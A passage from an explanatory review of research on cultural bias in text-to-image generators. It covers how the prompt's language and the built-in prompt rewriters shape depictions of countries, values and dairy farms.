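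The language of a prompt can change the picture. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) had native speakers translate prompts for pictures of people of 171 nationalities and other cultural identities into 13 languages, then tested seven open generators. In six of the seven, the pictures on average followed the language of the prompt more closely than the identity it named. Prompts in Finnish often produced snowy forests, whichever identity they named. The exception, AltDiffusion, usually followed the identity, but not in Finnish, Hindi or Amharic, three languages it wasn't trained on. A generator may therefore follow the language because it doesn't understand the sentence and reacts only to how the language looks. A prompt rewriter that knows Finnish well should be less prone to this.

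*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts in several languages often produce pictures that are culturally neutral or biased towards English-speaking cultures.

Language doesn't fully explain the ranking. Germany's prompts were in German, yet it scored lower than Australia and India did with English prompts. Comparing the United States with the United Kingdom avoids the language problem, but the difference between them is small.

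Urman and colleagues also ran a test on Switzerland. They compared pictures from three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian; the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added; and GPT Image's rewrite of that English prompt. The second and third versions differ only in wording, and the rewrite introduced fondue and lederhosen, although lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss. The words that distinguished the translated prompts from the English ones were less cultural, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". The test supports the main result outside the English-speaking countries, but only for one country, whose stereotype is unusually easy to draw.

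*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) best separates the effects of country and language. It tested six current systems on 960 social situations, such as a family setting the rules for their home, and measured values instead of objects. For example, a picture in which parents and children draw up the rules together suggests equality, and one in which a father dictates them would suggest hierarchy. Each system gets a score between −1 and +1 for each of six such contrasts. The table shows how much different changes to the prompt typically moved the scores.

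| Change to the prompt | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Add the United States, in English | 0.053 |
| Add China, in English | 0.137 |
| Add the United States, in Chinese | 0.060 |
| Add China, in Chinese | 0.092 |
| Switch from English to Chinese, no country | 0.072 |

In English, naming the United States changed less than naming China, as we would expect if the default is closer to the United States. Surprisingly, the same was true in Chinese, so a user who writes in Chinese apparently doesn't get China as the default. The Chinese result is weaker, because only one of the 36 changes was clearly beyond chance for either country. In English, seven changes were clearly beyond chance for China and none for the United States.

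These systems have built-in prompt rewriters, and Lyu and colleagues switched off the rewriter in two of them for comparison. Both rewriters made the pictures more individualistic. One prompt described a person following through on a choice between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan, and the rewriter in the generator HiDream changed it to describe someone alone on a mountain summit with outstretched arms. But one rewriter made people in the pictures seem to want more certainty and the other made them seem to want less, so rewriting doesn't push every system towards the same values.

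### When countries should differ

Urman and colleagues say that a high markedness score isn't necessarily a fault. A wedding in India should differ from a wedding with no country specified, and a system that ignored the country would score close to zero. The score doesn't distinguish accurate local detail from cliché, and the researchers judged the added words to be stereotypes based on their own reading of the word lists.

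A low score can also hide an error, as an earlier study of farm animals shows. In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) asked DALL·E 3 for 100 pictures of each of several kinds of farm. They then repeated the requests, telling it to use the prompt exactly as written, which almost always stopped the rewriting for simple prompts. The table gives the share of pictures of "a dairy farm" in each country that showed cows on pasture.

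| Country | With rewriting | Without rewriting | Actual access to pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90–100% | 4% | under 3% of milking cows |
| Germany | 90–100% | 6% | projected at 5% for 2025 |
| New Zealand | 90–100% | 29% | 99% |

The rewriter added green fields and grazing cows to the prompts for all three countries, erasing a real difference between them. For New Zealand, where nearly all dairy cows graze, the rewritten prompts gave the more accurate pictures. Since the rewriter made the same additions to "a dairy farm" with no country, the rewrites would probably have low markedness scores. The study also identifies rewriting as the cause more directly than the WORLDVIEW test does, because the same product made both sets of pictures. It appeared more than a year before Urman and colleagues called the rewriting step a "previously undocumented" source of stereotyping.
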